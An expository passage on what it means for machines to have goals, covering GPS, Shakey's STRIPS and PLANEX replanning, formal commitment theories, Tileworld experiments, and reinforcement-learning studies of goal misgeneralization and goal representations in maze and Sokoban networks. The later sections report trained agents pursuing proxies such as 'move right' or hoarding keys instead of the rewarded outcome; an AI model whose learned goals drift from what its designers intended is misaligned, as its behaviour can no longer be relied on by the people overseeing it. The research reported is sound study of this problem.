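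How much description a machine needs also depends on its method. Abel and Ho note that a goal in classical planning is typically a predicate on states, a test that any state either passes or fails. A program that tries every possibility needs only this test, because it just has to recognise a solution when it finds one. GPS needs a fuller description, because it has to find how the present state differs from the wanted one before it can look anything up in its table.

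### Naming a data structure GOAL

A sceptic could say that GPS has goals only because its programmers used the word. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this kind of complaint about the whole field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976; main passage quoted in Mitchell, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). Researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", and then assumed that the parts did what the names implied. He advised calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

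McDermott disliked the name "General Problem Solver" too, because it had caused a lot of needless excitement. C2 Wiki quotes the suggested replacement, "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". The program uses particular differences to guide its search through a network of possible states, so the new name describes it fairly without mentioning goals.

Most parts of the program in Newell's guide have names like G0034. The main problem-solving routine is R10, and the method for transforming one object into another is K40. But when Newell explains the end of the logic problem, he writes that the program "realizes it has solved the problem". At that point, a comparison finds no difference, and a signal called S30 passes back up through the waiting goals.

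Mitchell finds the same habit in more recent work, including a remark by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis that AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players. Mitchell accepts that people who say such things know AlphaGo doesn't have goals in the way humans do, but argues that the shorthand can mislead the public and can affect how experts think without their noticing.

McDermott is surely right that the name proves nothing, but we can ignore the name and look at how the program uses the structure. For Minsky, a description becomes an active goal when a process keeps changing conditions until they fit it. A description of a tower is not an active goal if it sits in memory while the machine does something else.

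GPS passes this test. Suppose we rename every goal "G0034" and give the program the same starting formula but a new target, "R, and P or Q". R is already on the correct side, so the program should skip the first swap. The only difference is the "if … then", which one rule removes. The program now applies one rule instead of three, although the starting formula, the rules and the table haven't changed. The goal's contents must have caused this change, whatever the goal is called.

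Programmers call quite different things goals. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) compares several languages for programming agents. It explains that a goal in AgentSpeak(L) and 3APL is in effect a plan, because it stands for an action the agent is to perform. In the language named GOAL, a goal is a state to bring about, such as holding a fork. The agent has already achieved this goal if someone hands it a fork, whereas an agent with a plan to pick up a fork might go and pick up another one.

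GPS uses the word "goal" both for a wanted state, such as "transform A into B", and for an instruction, such as "apply this operator to A". The instruction makes sense only because of the goals above it in the tree, and Minsky's account of having a goal fits the goal at the top much better than those at the bottom.

Programmers still write goals down for machines to use. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores a graph of goals and their prerequisites outside a language model. When a user asks for something, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and the model uses it to work out an ordered plan. GPS identified the boat as a prerequisite only when an operator failed, whereas this system can look up prerequisites before it starts. By the same test we applied to GPS, the system would not be pursuing the goals in the graph if the model produced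 the same plan whatever the graph contained.

### Whether difference-engines really want anything

Minsky thinks it is futile to argue about whether GPS really wants to prove anything, partly because physicists can describe a rolling ball as a difference-engine too. *Intentions* treats "goal" as a word to use when it gives us a simpler description than describing the machinery would, as it did with AlphaGo. Minsky also thinks people want things in too many ways for any single scheme to cover, but he still considers the difference-engine the most useful account of goals so far.

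This is a good reason to study the machine without first settling what "want" means. But some questions about a machine's goals are not matters of convenience. We can examine Builder to find out whether it contains a description of a tower, and change GPS's target to find out whether it uses its description. If someone accepts both answers and still asks whether GPS really wants to finish the proof, they may be asking whether it feels anything, which neither the three kinds of goal nor the table of differences was meant to explain.

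## Shakey and the Tileworld agents, which must replan or give up

The General Problem Solver's operators, such as swapping the two halves of a formula, always worked. But a robot that sets out to push a box into the next room may find that the door is shut, that the box has gone, or that someone has already moved it there. It then has to try again, skip ahead, make a new plan or give up. Its response is good evidence of whether it was pursuing a goal or just carrying out instructions.

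### Shakey and its planner

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on a wheeled robot named Shakey. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that it was about the size of a small refrigerator and got its name because its television camera shook when it moved. It also had a range-finder, touch-sensitive feelers and a bar for pushing boxes. A computer controlled it by radio, and its world consisted of seven rooms, eight doors and several large boxes.

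*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) divides the system into five levels. The lowest was the vehicle, and the next was simple commands such as "roll" and "tilt". The third level combined these commands into actions such as pushing an object or going to a place, and could correct small errors without help. Above it were two programs, STRIPS, which made plans, and PLANEX, which carried them out.

STRIPS worked from a model of the world, which for one set of experiments contained 170 statements in formal logic, such as "box 1 is in room 2". A task was another statement, and STRIPS looked for a sequence of actions that would make it true. The program had three pieces of information about each action:

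- *Preconditions* are the facts that must be true before the robot can act. To go through a door from room 1 to room 2, it must be in room 1, and the door must connect the two rooms.
- *Deletions* are the facts that the action makes false. The robot is no longer in room 1.
- *Additions* are the facts that it makes true. The robot is now in room 2.

STRIPS chose actions by means-ends analysis, as the General Problem Solver did. Suppose the robot is in room 1, the only box is in room 2, and the task is to have a box in room 1. Pushing the box through the door would get it into room 1, but the robot has to be in room 2 to do that. The plan is therefore to go into room 2 and push the box back through the door.

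STRIPS planned as if an action changed only what its two lists mentioned and nothing else changed in the meantime. In real rooms, the result of a step often differed from the prediction. The simplest remedy would have been to replan after every step, but *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) rejected this as too slow. STRIPS once needed more than twelve minutes to find a seven-step plan.

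Comparing the whole model with the whole prediction after every step wouldn't have helped either, because the two would hardly ever match exactly and most of the differences wouldn't matter to the plan. PLANEX needed a way to identify the facts that affected the plan.

### The triangle table

Fikes and colleagues illustrate their solution with an imaginary task, since Shakey couldn't close windows or work light switches. Someone tells the robot to close a window and turn off a light. It plans to push box 1 to the window, climb onto the box, close the window and then turn off the light.

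The system stores the plan in a triangle table, which records what each step needs and where that comes from. A simplified table for this plan might look like this:

| Needed for | True from the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 | Added by step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: push a box to the window | The robot can push a box | | | | |
| Step 2: climb the box | | A box is under the window | | | |
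| Step 3: close the window | | | The robot is on a box under the window | | |
| Step 4: turn off the light | The robot can get to the light | | | | |
| The goal | | | | The window is closed | The light is off |

Each column shows what a step is for. The robot pushes the box only to get a box under the window, and it needs one there only to climb. A full triangle table also lists side effects, but it marks the facts that a later step or the goal depends on, and PLANEX checks only those.

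For each step, PLANEX can read off a kernel, the set of facts that must already be true for the plan to succeed from that step onward. The kernel for step 3 contains two facts, that the robot is on a box under the window and that it can get to the light. It doesn't include the window being closed, because step 3 closes it. The kernel for the goal is the goal itself.

After every action, PLANEX works backwards through the kernels:

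1. If the goal is true, it stops.
2. If not, it checks the kernel for the last step, then the one for the step before that, and so on until it finds one that is true.
3. It carries out the step that belongs to that kernel, and then starts again from the goal.
4. If no kernel is true, it asks STRIPS for a new plan.

PLANEX skips a step when a later kernel is already true, and repeats a step when that step's kernel is still the latest one that is true. It has no separate rules for skipping or repeating.

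### The box already under the window

In the example, the robot fails to get box 1 to the window because another box is already there. PLANEX first checks the goal, which is false because the window is open and the light is on. The kernel for step 4 is false because the window is open, and the kernel for step 3 is false because the robot is still on the floor. But the kernel for step 2 requires a box under the window, and there is one, so the robot can leave box 1 where it is and climb on the other box.

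This works only because the triangle table leaves the box unspecified. STRIPS first produces a plan that names box 1 throughout. The system then replaces such names with blanks and, before the robot sets off, fills in the ones that the task requires. The task specifies a particular window and light but no particular box, so the robot must use that window and light but can use any suitable box. If the task had been to put box 1 under the window, the second box would have been an obstacle.

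A robot following a script starts each step because it has finished the last one. It might push box 1 against the other box until its wheels slipped, or stop because it couldn't finish the first step. PLANEX chooses the next step based on what the goal still requires. If a passer-by closed the window while the robot was fetching the box, the kernel for step 4 would be true, and PLANEX would send the robot straight to the light.

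PLANEX also follows a script, namely the four instructions above. Fikes and Nilsson mention later systems that build the kernel tests into the plan as conditions, so that an ordinary program monitors itself by running. We can call all of these programs scripts, but they take account of what each step was for, so they behave differently from a script that does not when a stranger moves a box.

PLANEX does this only within the limits of its triangle table. A sturdy desk under the window might serve as well as a box, but the robot would ignore it because the kernel requires a box. The table also doesn't record why the window should be closed. A person who wanted to keep out the rain might leave the window open if the rain stopped, but the robot would close it anyway.

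### Repeating, skipping and replanning

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, works through a longer example in which the robot's model is wrong in three ways. The task is to bring three boxes together. Boxes 1 and 2 are in the robot's room, and box 3 is next door. The model has box 1 in the wrong place, leaves out a fifth box altogether, and shows a closed door as open. STRIPS makes a six-step plan, and the robot discovers the mistakes one at a time:

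1. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into box 5. It backs away, takes a picture and adds the new box to the model. The facts needed for going to box 1 are still true, so PLANEX repeats the step, and this time the robot plans a route around box 5.
2. The robot arrives where box 1 should be and finds nothing there. It takes another picture and corrects the model, which now shows that box 1 is already next to box 2. PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together.
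3. The robot goes to the door of the next room and finds it closed. No kernel is true, so PLANEX calls STRIPS.

STRIPS only needs to find a way to make any one of the old kernels true, rather than solve the whole problem again. It finds a five-step detour through two other doors that brings box 3 into the right room. PLANEX then carries out the last step of the original plan, pushing box 3 against box 2.

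The real Shakey faced a similar test, which its makers filmed. They told it to block a doorway with box 2, then put a box it had no record of in front of another door on its route. Shakey detected the box with its camera, named it box 3 and recorded that it was blocking the door. Nilsson explains that PLANEX could then use the same general plan with different rooms and doors filled in, so Shakey took another route without help from STRIPS. Shakey could do this because its plan left the choice of doors open and its model contained the other doors. The campus robot at the locked gate had the coordinates of its destination but no way to find the open east gate.

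But PLANEX can get stuck repeating an action that fails. If the failure doesn't change the model, the latest true kernel is still the same, so PLANEX orders the same action again. The published procedure doesn't count attempts. The robot reached box 1 on its second try because the collision had added box 5 to the model. If the feelers hadn't registered the collision, the robot might have kept driving into box 5.

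### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

An agent that gives up at the first difficulty hardly has a goal, and one that never gives up may waste its life on something impossible. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to say exactly how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop a goal. In their definition, an agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* when three things are true:

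- BEL(*x*, ¬*p*)
- GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)
- BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always", so □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. In the first line, the agent believes that *p* isn't yet true, and in the second, it wants *p* to be true later. In the third, before the agent stops wanting this, it must come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

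For a delivery robot, *p* might be that the box is in Dr Osei's office. The robot has a persistent goal if it believes the box isn't there yet, wants it there, and will keep wanting this until it believes that the box has arrived or never can. Because only the robot's beliefs matter, it may drop the goal if it leaves the box in the wrong office and believes it has succeeded, but it has to keep the goal if someone else delivers the box without its noticing.

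Under this strict definition, someone with a persistent goal of finding a lost umbrella can't stop because the search has become tedious or because umbrellas are cheap. Cohen and Levesque therefore also describe a weaker kind of commitment, which lets the agent drop a goal under some further condition. The robot could then stop if it came to believe that the chemist no longer wanted the box delivered.

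### Wanting a filling without wanting the pain

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, raise a more serious objection about what counts as a goal. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent believes whatever is true in every course of events it thinks possible. It chooses among these courses of events, and its goals are whatever is true in all the ones it chooses. But anything true in every course of events it thinks possible is also true in every one it chooses, so everything the agent believes is also one of its goals.

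On this account, someone who believes the sun will rise tomorrow has the sunrise as a goal, and someone who is going to the dentist and believes fillings always hurt has the goal of being in pain.

The third line of the definition prevents some of these goals from being persistent. Suppose the patient hears about anaesthetics and stops believing that the filling will hurt. Some of the futures she has chosen no longer include the pain. She has dropped the goal without coming to believe that she is in pain or that she never will be, so the goal wasn't persistent.

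But suppose she never hears about anaesthetics. Before the appointment she believes she isn't in pain, every future she has chosen includes pain later, and neither of these changes until the drill starts. The pain now satisfies all three lines. Rao and Georgeff insist that an agent shouldn't have to adopt a side effect as a goal, however persistent its beliefs are. This seems right, since not knowing about anaesthetics doesn't show that she wants to be hurt. We could find out whether she does by offering her an anaesthetic.

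Their own theory loosens the connection between beliefs and goals. Each possible world is a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. The agent must believe that it could achieve its goals by choosing the right branches, but its goal worlds may include some that it doesn't believe possible. The patient can therefore have a goal world in which the filling doesn't hurt. Because the pain is missing from that world, it isn't a goal, while the filling is in all her goal worlds.

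### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff also treat intentions separately from goals, which lets them define several rules for keeping an intention. In each, the agent keeps an intention to bring about *p* until a certain condition is met:

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | BEL(*p*) |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*) |
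| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇*p*) |

The diamond means "eventually", and "optional" means "on at least one of the branches open to the agent".

At the locked gate, a blindly committed robot would stay until it believed it had delivered the box. A single-minded robot would leave when it no longer believed there was a way to the office. An open-minded robot could also leave if the delivery was no longer one of its goals, perhaps because the chemist had cancelled it. Rao and Georgeff are especially interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means.

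Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's definition, but it allows an agent to give up slightly sooner. If a robot becomes unsure whether any gate is open, it no longer believes that it can reach the office, so single-minded commitment allows it to stop. But it doesn't yet believe that reaching the office is impossible, so under Cohen and Levesque's definition it must continue.

These rules can have odd consequences. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so every such agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. If all its beliefs are true, it will succeed, however hard the task. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the proof doesn't depend on the agent doing anything about its intention.

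A real robot at a gate that never opens can't satisfy all these assumptions. It will either keep its intention forever, drop it without believing it has succeeded, or believe something false. Rao and Georgeff then prove a more useful result about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and remembers what it expected its actions to achieve. A rule for dropping goals is therefore only part of an account of pursuing them, because an agent can follow the rule while doing nothing to achieve its goal.

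The rules also don't specify how often an agent should stop to check whether its goal is still possible or worth having. Checking takes time, and the world may change while the agent is thinking.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

To study this problem, researchers built the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a robot pushes tiles into holes while the world changes unpredictably. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) presents it as a way to vary both the agent and its surroundings, and proposes that the best way for an agent to manage its deliberation depends largely on the kind of world it is in.

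Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simpler version of Tileworld, where the agent scored points by reaching holes before they disappeared. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed fast, cautious agents could do better, because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and noticed new opportunities.

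An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose every hole is 20 squares away, each step takes one second, and choosing a hole and a route takes half a second. A bold agent deliberates once and reaches the hole in 20.5 seconds. A cautious agent deliberates before every step and takes 30 seconds. Now suppose some holes close just after the agent's fourth step. The cautious agent has lost 6 seconds when it turns to another hole, but the bold agent loses 20.5 seconds because it walks all the way to where the hole used to be.

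If a fraction *f* of the holes close in this way, the average number of seconds for each hole reached is

bold: 20.5 / (1 − *f*)

cautious: 30 + 6*f* / (1 − *f*)

We can add a third agent that deliberates only once per trip but checks its hole after every step, and chooses another if the hole has closed. If checking takes no time, this agent loses only 4.5 seconds on a failed trip.

| Holes that close | Bold | Cautious | Bold, with a glance |
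|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 30.0 | 20.5 |
| 10% | 22.8 | 30.7 | 21.0 |
| 40% | 34.2 | 34.0 | 23.5 |
| 60% | 51.3 | 39.0 | 27.3 |

The bold and cautious agents do about equally well when 40% of the holes close. If deliberating took two seconds instead of half a second, that figure would rise to about 79%. The calculation slightly favors the cautious agent because it leaves out the extra time that agent's slower trips would give the holes to close.

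The third agent does best because it checks the one fact its plan depends on without reconsidering everything else. PLANEX does much the same when it checks a kernel. But both can miss opportunities. The third agent would walk past a new hole that opened beside it, and PLANEX will continue with an old plan that still works even if a much shorter one has become available. Fikes and Nilsson say PLANEX keeps the old plan on the assumption that replanning takes a lot of computing time. This choice would be harder to justify with a faster planner.

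The most persistent agent, then, is not necessarily the most goal-directed. The bold agent follows the same rule in every row of the table. It looks purposeful and efficient when no holes close, but when most of them close, it spends much of its time walking to holes that are no longer there.

### Giving up for a reason

Barandiaran and Rama divide purposive behaviour into three stages. In the first, a goal begins to shape the behaviour. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note on a walk bends down in order to pick it up, but wasn't walking in order to find it. In the second, the agent shows plasticity and persistence. The third is the ending, which may be a success or a failure, and their requirements for it distinguish giving up from merely stopping.

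After a success, the agent should move on to something else that matters to it. After a failure, it may try again, but not blindly. Knocking on a door several times is sensible because one knock may not be enough, whereas a faulty washing machine repeats the same programme whether or not the clothes are clean. An agent might also adjust its method, as a darts player does after a miss, or switch to a different one.

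By this standard, PLANEX persists sensibly when the robot goes round box 5 on its second attempt, but it would persist blindly if the robot kept driving into a box that its feelers couldn't detect.

The remaining option is to abandon the goal. Barandiaran and Rama think of goals as nested, each serving a larger one. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale and finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry. The guest gives up on finding any in the house but still wants ginger ale, so tries a shop and then a café. If the café had none either, the guest could drink something else, since the ginger ale was partly a way to feel at ease at the party. Abandoning a goal is coherent when the agent's next action makes sense given the purpose of that goal.

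For Barandiaran and Rama, real abandonment of a goal leaves a trace, such as frustration, regret or relief, that changes what the agent goes on to pursue. Halting doesn't count, and neither does recording a failure if the record has no further effect. Even a robot that halts after completing its task may be indifferent to its success, because it may only have reached the end of its instructions. They trace all of an agent's goals back to its need to maintain itself as an organised web of habits, and Shakey had no such need. When PLANEX found that the goal was true, it stopped, and a person at a keyboard gave Shakey its next task.

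This combines two separable requirements. One is that failure should matter to the agent because its own continued existence is ultimately at stake. No machine described so far meets that requirement, but goals may not need it. A hospital porter may pursue a delivery for the patient's sake, and it seems forced to say that the porter's self-maintenance makes the delivery a goal.

The other requirement is that an agent should give up in a way that fits its larger purposes, and a machine could meet this one. Shakey partly met it when it gave up on a blocked door and chose another, because going through the first door was only a way to reach the room. It could do the same for any goal that was a step toward another goal in its plan. But it had no larger purpose behind the task that someone had typed in, so if that task proved impossible, it had no basis for choosing a different one.

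If the delivery robot at the fence were single-minded and concluded that it couldn't reach the office, it could drop its goal, as the rule allows, and wait beside the bicycle shed while the chemist's samples spoiled. To do better, it would need a record of why the chemist wanted the samples delivered. It might then take them back to the laboratory or ask where Dr Osei had gone.

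## Networks trained by reward to reach a coin, find cheese and push boxes

A person typed Shakey's tasks at a keyboard, and the planner stored each one as a statement we can read. Engineers who train a network by reward don't write down a goal for it. They choose what to reward, run the network through a task millions of times, and let the training procedure strengthen whatever earned more reward. If the trained network reliably reaches a coin, we still don't know whether it was heading for the coin.

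### How reward shapes a policy

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the process using Q-learning, the method behind a network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow in total if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

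error = *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a coin worth 10 lies two steps to the right of the start. All estimates begin at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each update adds half the error.

| Run | Estimate for the first step right | Estimate for the second step right |
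|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many runs | 9 | 10 |

The first step earns no reward. Its estimate rises because it leads to a place whose estimate is already high, so credit passes back from the coin to the earlier steps. But the finished table doesn't record that the reward came from a coin, and it would contain the same numbers if the reward had come from ringing a bell in the same place.

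The networks below learned by related methods. Each has an output called the actor, which gives a probability for each possible action, and another called the critic, which estimates the reward still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make the actor more likely to choose that action in similar situations.

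The reward goes to the procedure that adjusts the weights, not to the network. A network might come to represent reward and act to get more of it, but training doesn't require this. Training favours any network that does the rewarded thing, whatever the reason it does so.

### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the difference with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

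The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong thing. An agent that fell into a pit would have failed from a lack of skill instead.

The agent often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels, and that agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Counting coins would therefore have been a poor way to find out what the agent was doing.

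Several goals fit the training record equally well, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were always together. They lead to different behaviour only when someone separates them:

| Possible goal | If the coin is halfway along | If the agent can pass through the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Go to the coin | Go wherever the coin is |
| Reach the end wall | Run past the coin | Stop at the wall or return to it |
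| Move right | Run past the coin | Go through and continue |

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. "Move right" is therefore the best of the three descriptions of the actor. The critic, which is part of the same trained system, instead gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

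There may be no fact about whether the agent's goal or its belief was wrong, because it had so little inside it. It could have been after the coin, or the reward, but had a false belief about where to find it, like the delivery robot with an outdated directory. But a person with a false belief about a coin would look around after reaching the end and finding nothing. *CoinRun* describes a level in which the standard agent stays stuck while an agent trained differently goes back for the coin. The network that Langosco and colleagues used also had no memory from one moment to the next, so it couldn't register that it had arrived and found no coin.

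When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go to coins anywhere. The remedy was simple here, but a designer can separate two things in training only after noticing that they go together.

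Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues revealed more such pairs. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest. The reward had strengthened key-collecting but carried no information about what the keys were for. The General Problem Solver would have sought a key only when a missing key blocked an operator.

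An agent may have learned something even simpler than "move right". *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to reach a square in the top right corner while avoiding lava. Its policy was a short list of readable tests, which showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, so it followed the wall rather than aiming for the corner. Predicting which of these possibilities training will produce is still a research problem, and is the subject of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

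### Eleven channels that track cheese

Most networks are harder to interpret than that list of tests. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a larger network, with 3.5 million weights, that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

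In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right about whether it would do so in 82.4% of cases. For a given number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the network was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was shorter, even if there was a wall in between.

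The network trained to find cheese has 128 channels about halfway through. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of values that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven of them, high values appeared where the cheese was and moved when the cheese moved.

To find out whether the network used the values in these channels, the researchers replaced them with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's position, so they must carry some other information too.

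The researchers then set a single value, out of 32,768, to +5.5. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The change worked less well the further the chosen square was from the usual route to the top right corner. They scored each attempt by the average probability that the network gave to the correct move on the way to the chosen square. Changing one value scored 0.647, and changing values in all eleven channels scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

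Some larger edits worked in only one direction. The researchers recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that pattern of changes made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it didn't make the network more likely to. A similar pattern for the corner had an effect only when added.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They call the eleven channels goal representations. The channels describe where the cheese is, and the network uses them to choose its moves. But setting a value to +5.5 may make cheese appear to be in a new place without giving the network a new goal, just as playing engine noise from a buoy can redirect a torpedo without changing what it homes in on. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese pattern often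 had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting the cheese. In the General Problem Solver, the present situation and the wanted one were separate records, so we could change the second without changing the first. In the maze network, the same eleven channels seem to record both.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them. Some mistakes are therefore permanent, unlike a mouse's wrong turn in a maze. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, so good players look ahead.

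Guez and colleagues designed a network in 2019 that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban very well, although they gave it no procedure for searching ahead and no model of what its moves would do. It solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before its first move. This looks like planning, but the network could instead have learned many rules of thumb that work better with more computation.

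Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. They trained probes, small classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own steps. Probes given only the picture of the board did far worse, so the successful ones were using information the network had already computed.

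Drawn as arrows, these predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions of what it would do afterwards became more accurate.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. They added the internal pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

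| Layer of the network | Longer walk | With random patterns | Longer push | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan in a similar network without probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high value on a square means that the agent, or a box on that square, will move in a particular direction. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Changing the box channels directly made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of attempts, slightly more than the 82.5% they achieved using probes.

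They could also explain how the network makes a plan:

1. High values appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Certain weights extend these into paths, a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value appears there, spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another path can replace it.
4. If two paths for the same box remain, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

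Shakey planned a way round box 5 only after bumping into it, but this network can drop a blocked route before the agent moves. Someone who watched only the agent wouldn't know about the dropped route, and the agent's moves could have come from rules of thumb. The main thing the internal evidence adds is that the network evaluates actions it doesn't take.

The network also differs from its reward in a way that is hard to see from the agent's behavior. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, but the values in the network's path channels don't reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network pursues a goal by internal planning, and that what it learned to value differs from the reward, though harmlessly.

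We learn much more from these experiments about how the network gets boxes to targets than about whether the targets are its goal. The edits by Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the destination. A test like moving the coin would have to separate the targets from whatever else always accompanied them in training.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a test for whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical version with rats. The rats first learn that one action produces grain pellets and another produces sucrose pellets. They then get an hour to eat as much as they like of one of the foods. Immediately afterwards, they can perform both actions for ten minutes, but neither produces food.

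If a rat that is full of grain now avoids the action that earned it grain, it must be using two pieces of information: that the action leads to grain, and that grain is no longer worth having. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. If the rat carries on as before, they call the behaviour a habit. Experimenters have to withhold the food during the test, because a rat that received unwanted grain could learn from experience to stop.

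According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to stop pressing a lever for devalued food after moderate training, but continue after extensive training. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a related distinction between rats that learn to make a certain turn in a maze and rats that find their way to a place. Researchers have also used devaluation in mazes, often by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill.

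We can apply the test to the Q-learning table by making the coin worthless when the estimates for the two steps are 9 and 10. The agent can learn of the change only by making the trip, so its estimates stay the same at first and it still takes the first step. It also takes the second, gets no reward, and lowers that step's estimate from 10 to 5. The estimate for the first step doesn't start to fall until the next run, when it drops to 6.75.

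Suppose instead that an agent stores the facts separately: the first step leads to the middle square, the second leads to the coin, and the coin is worth 10. If we change the 10 to 0, the agent can work out before moving that there is no reason to set off. Researchers often treat model-free systems, like the earlier one, as models of habit and model-based systems, like this one, as models of goal-directed action, but the match isn't exact. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, points out that experimenters define a habit as a response that forms through repetition, whatever its outcome, while computational models have used a different definition. The numbers in a Q-learning table do depend on past outcomes, though they are slow to reflect new ones.

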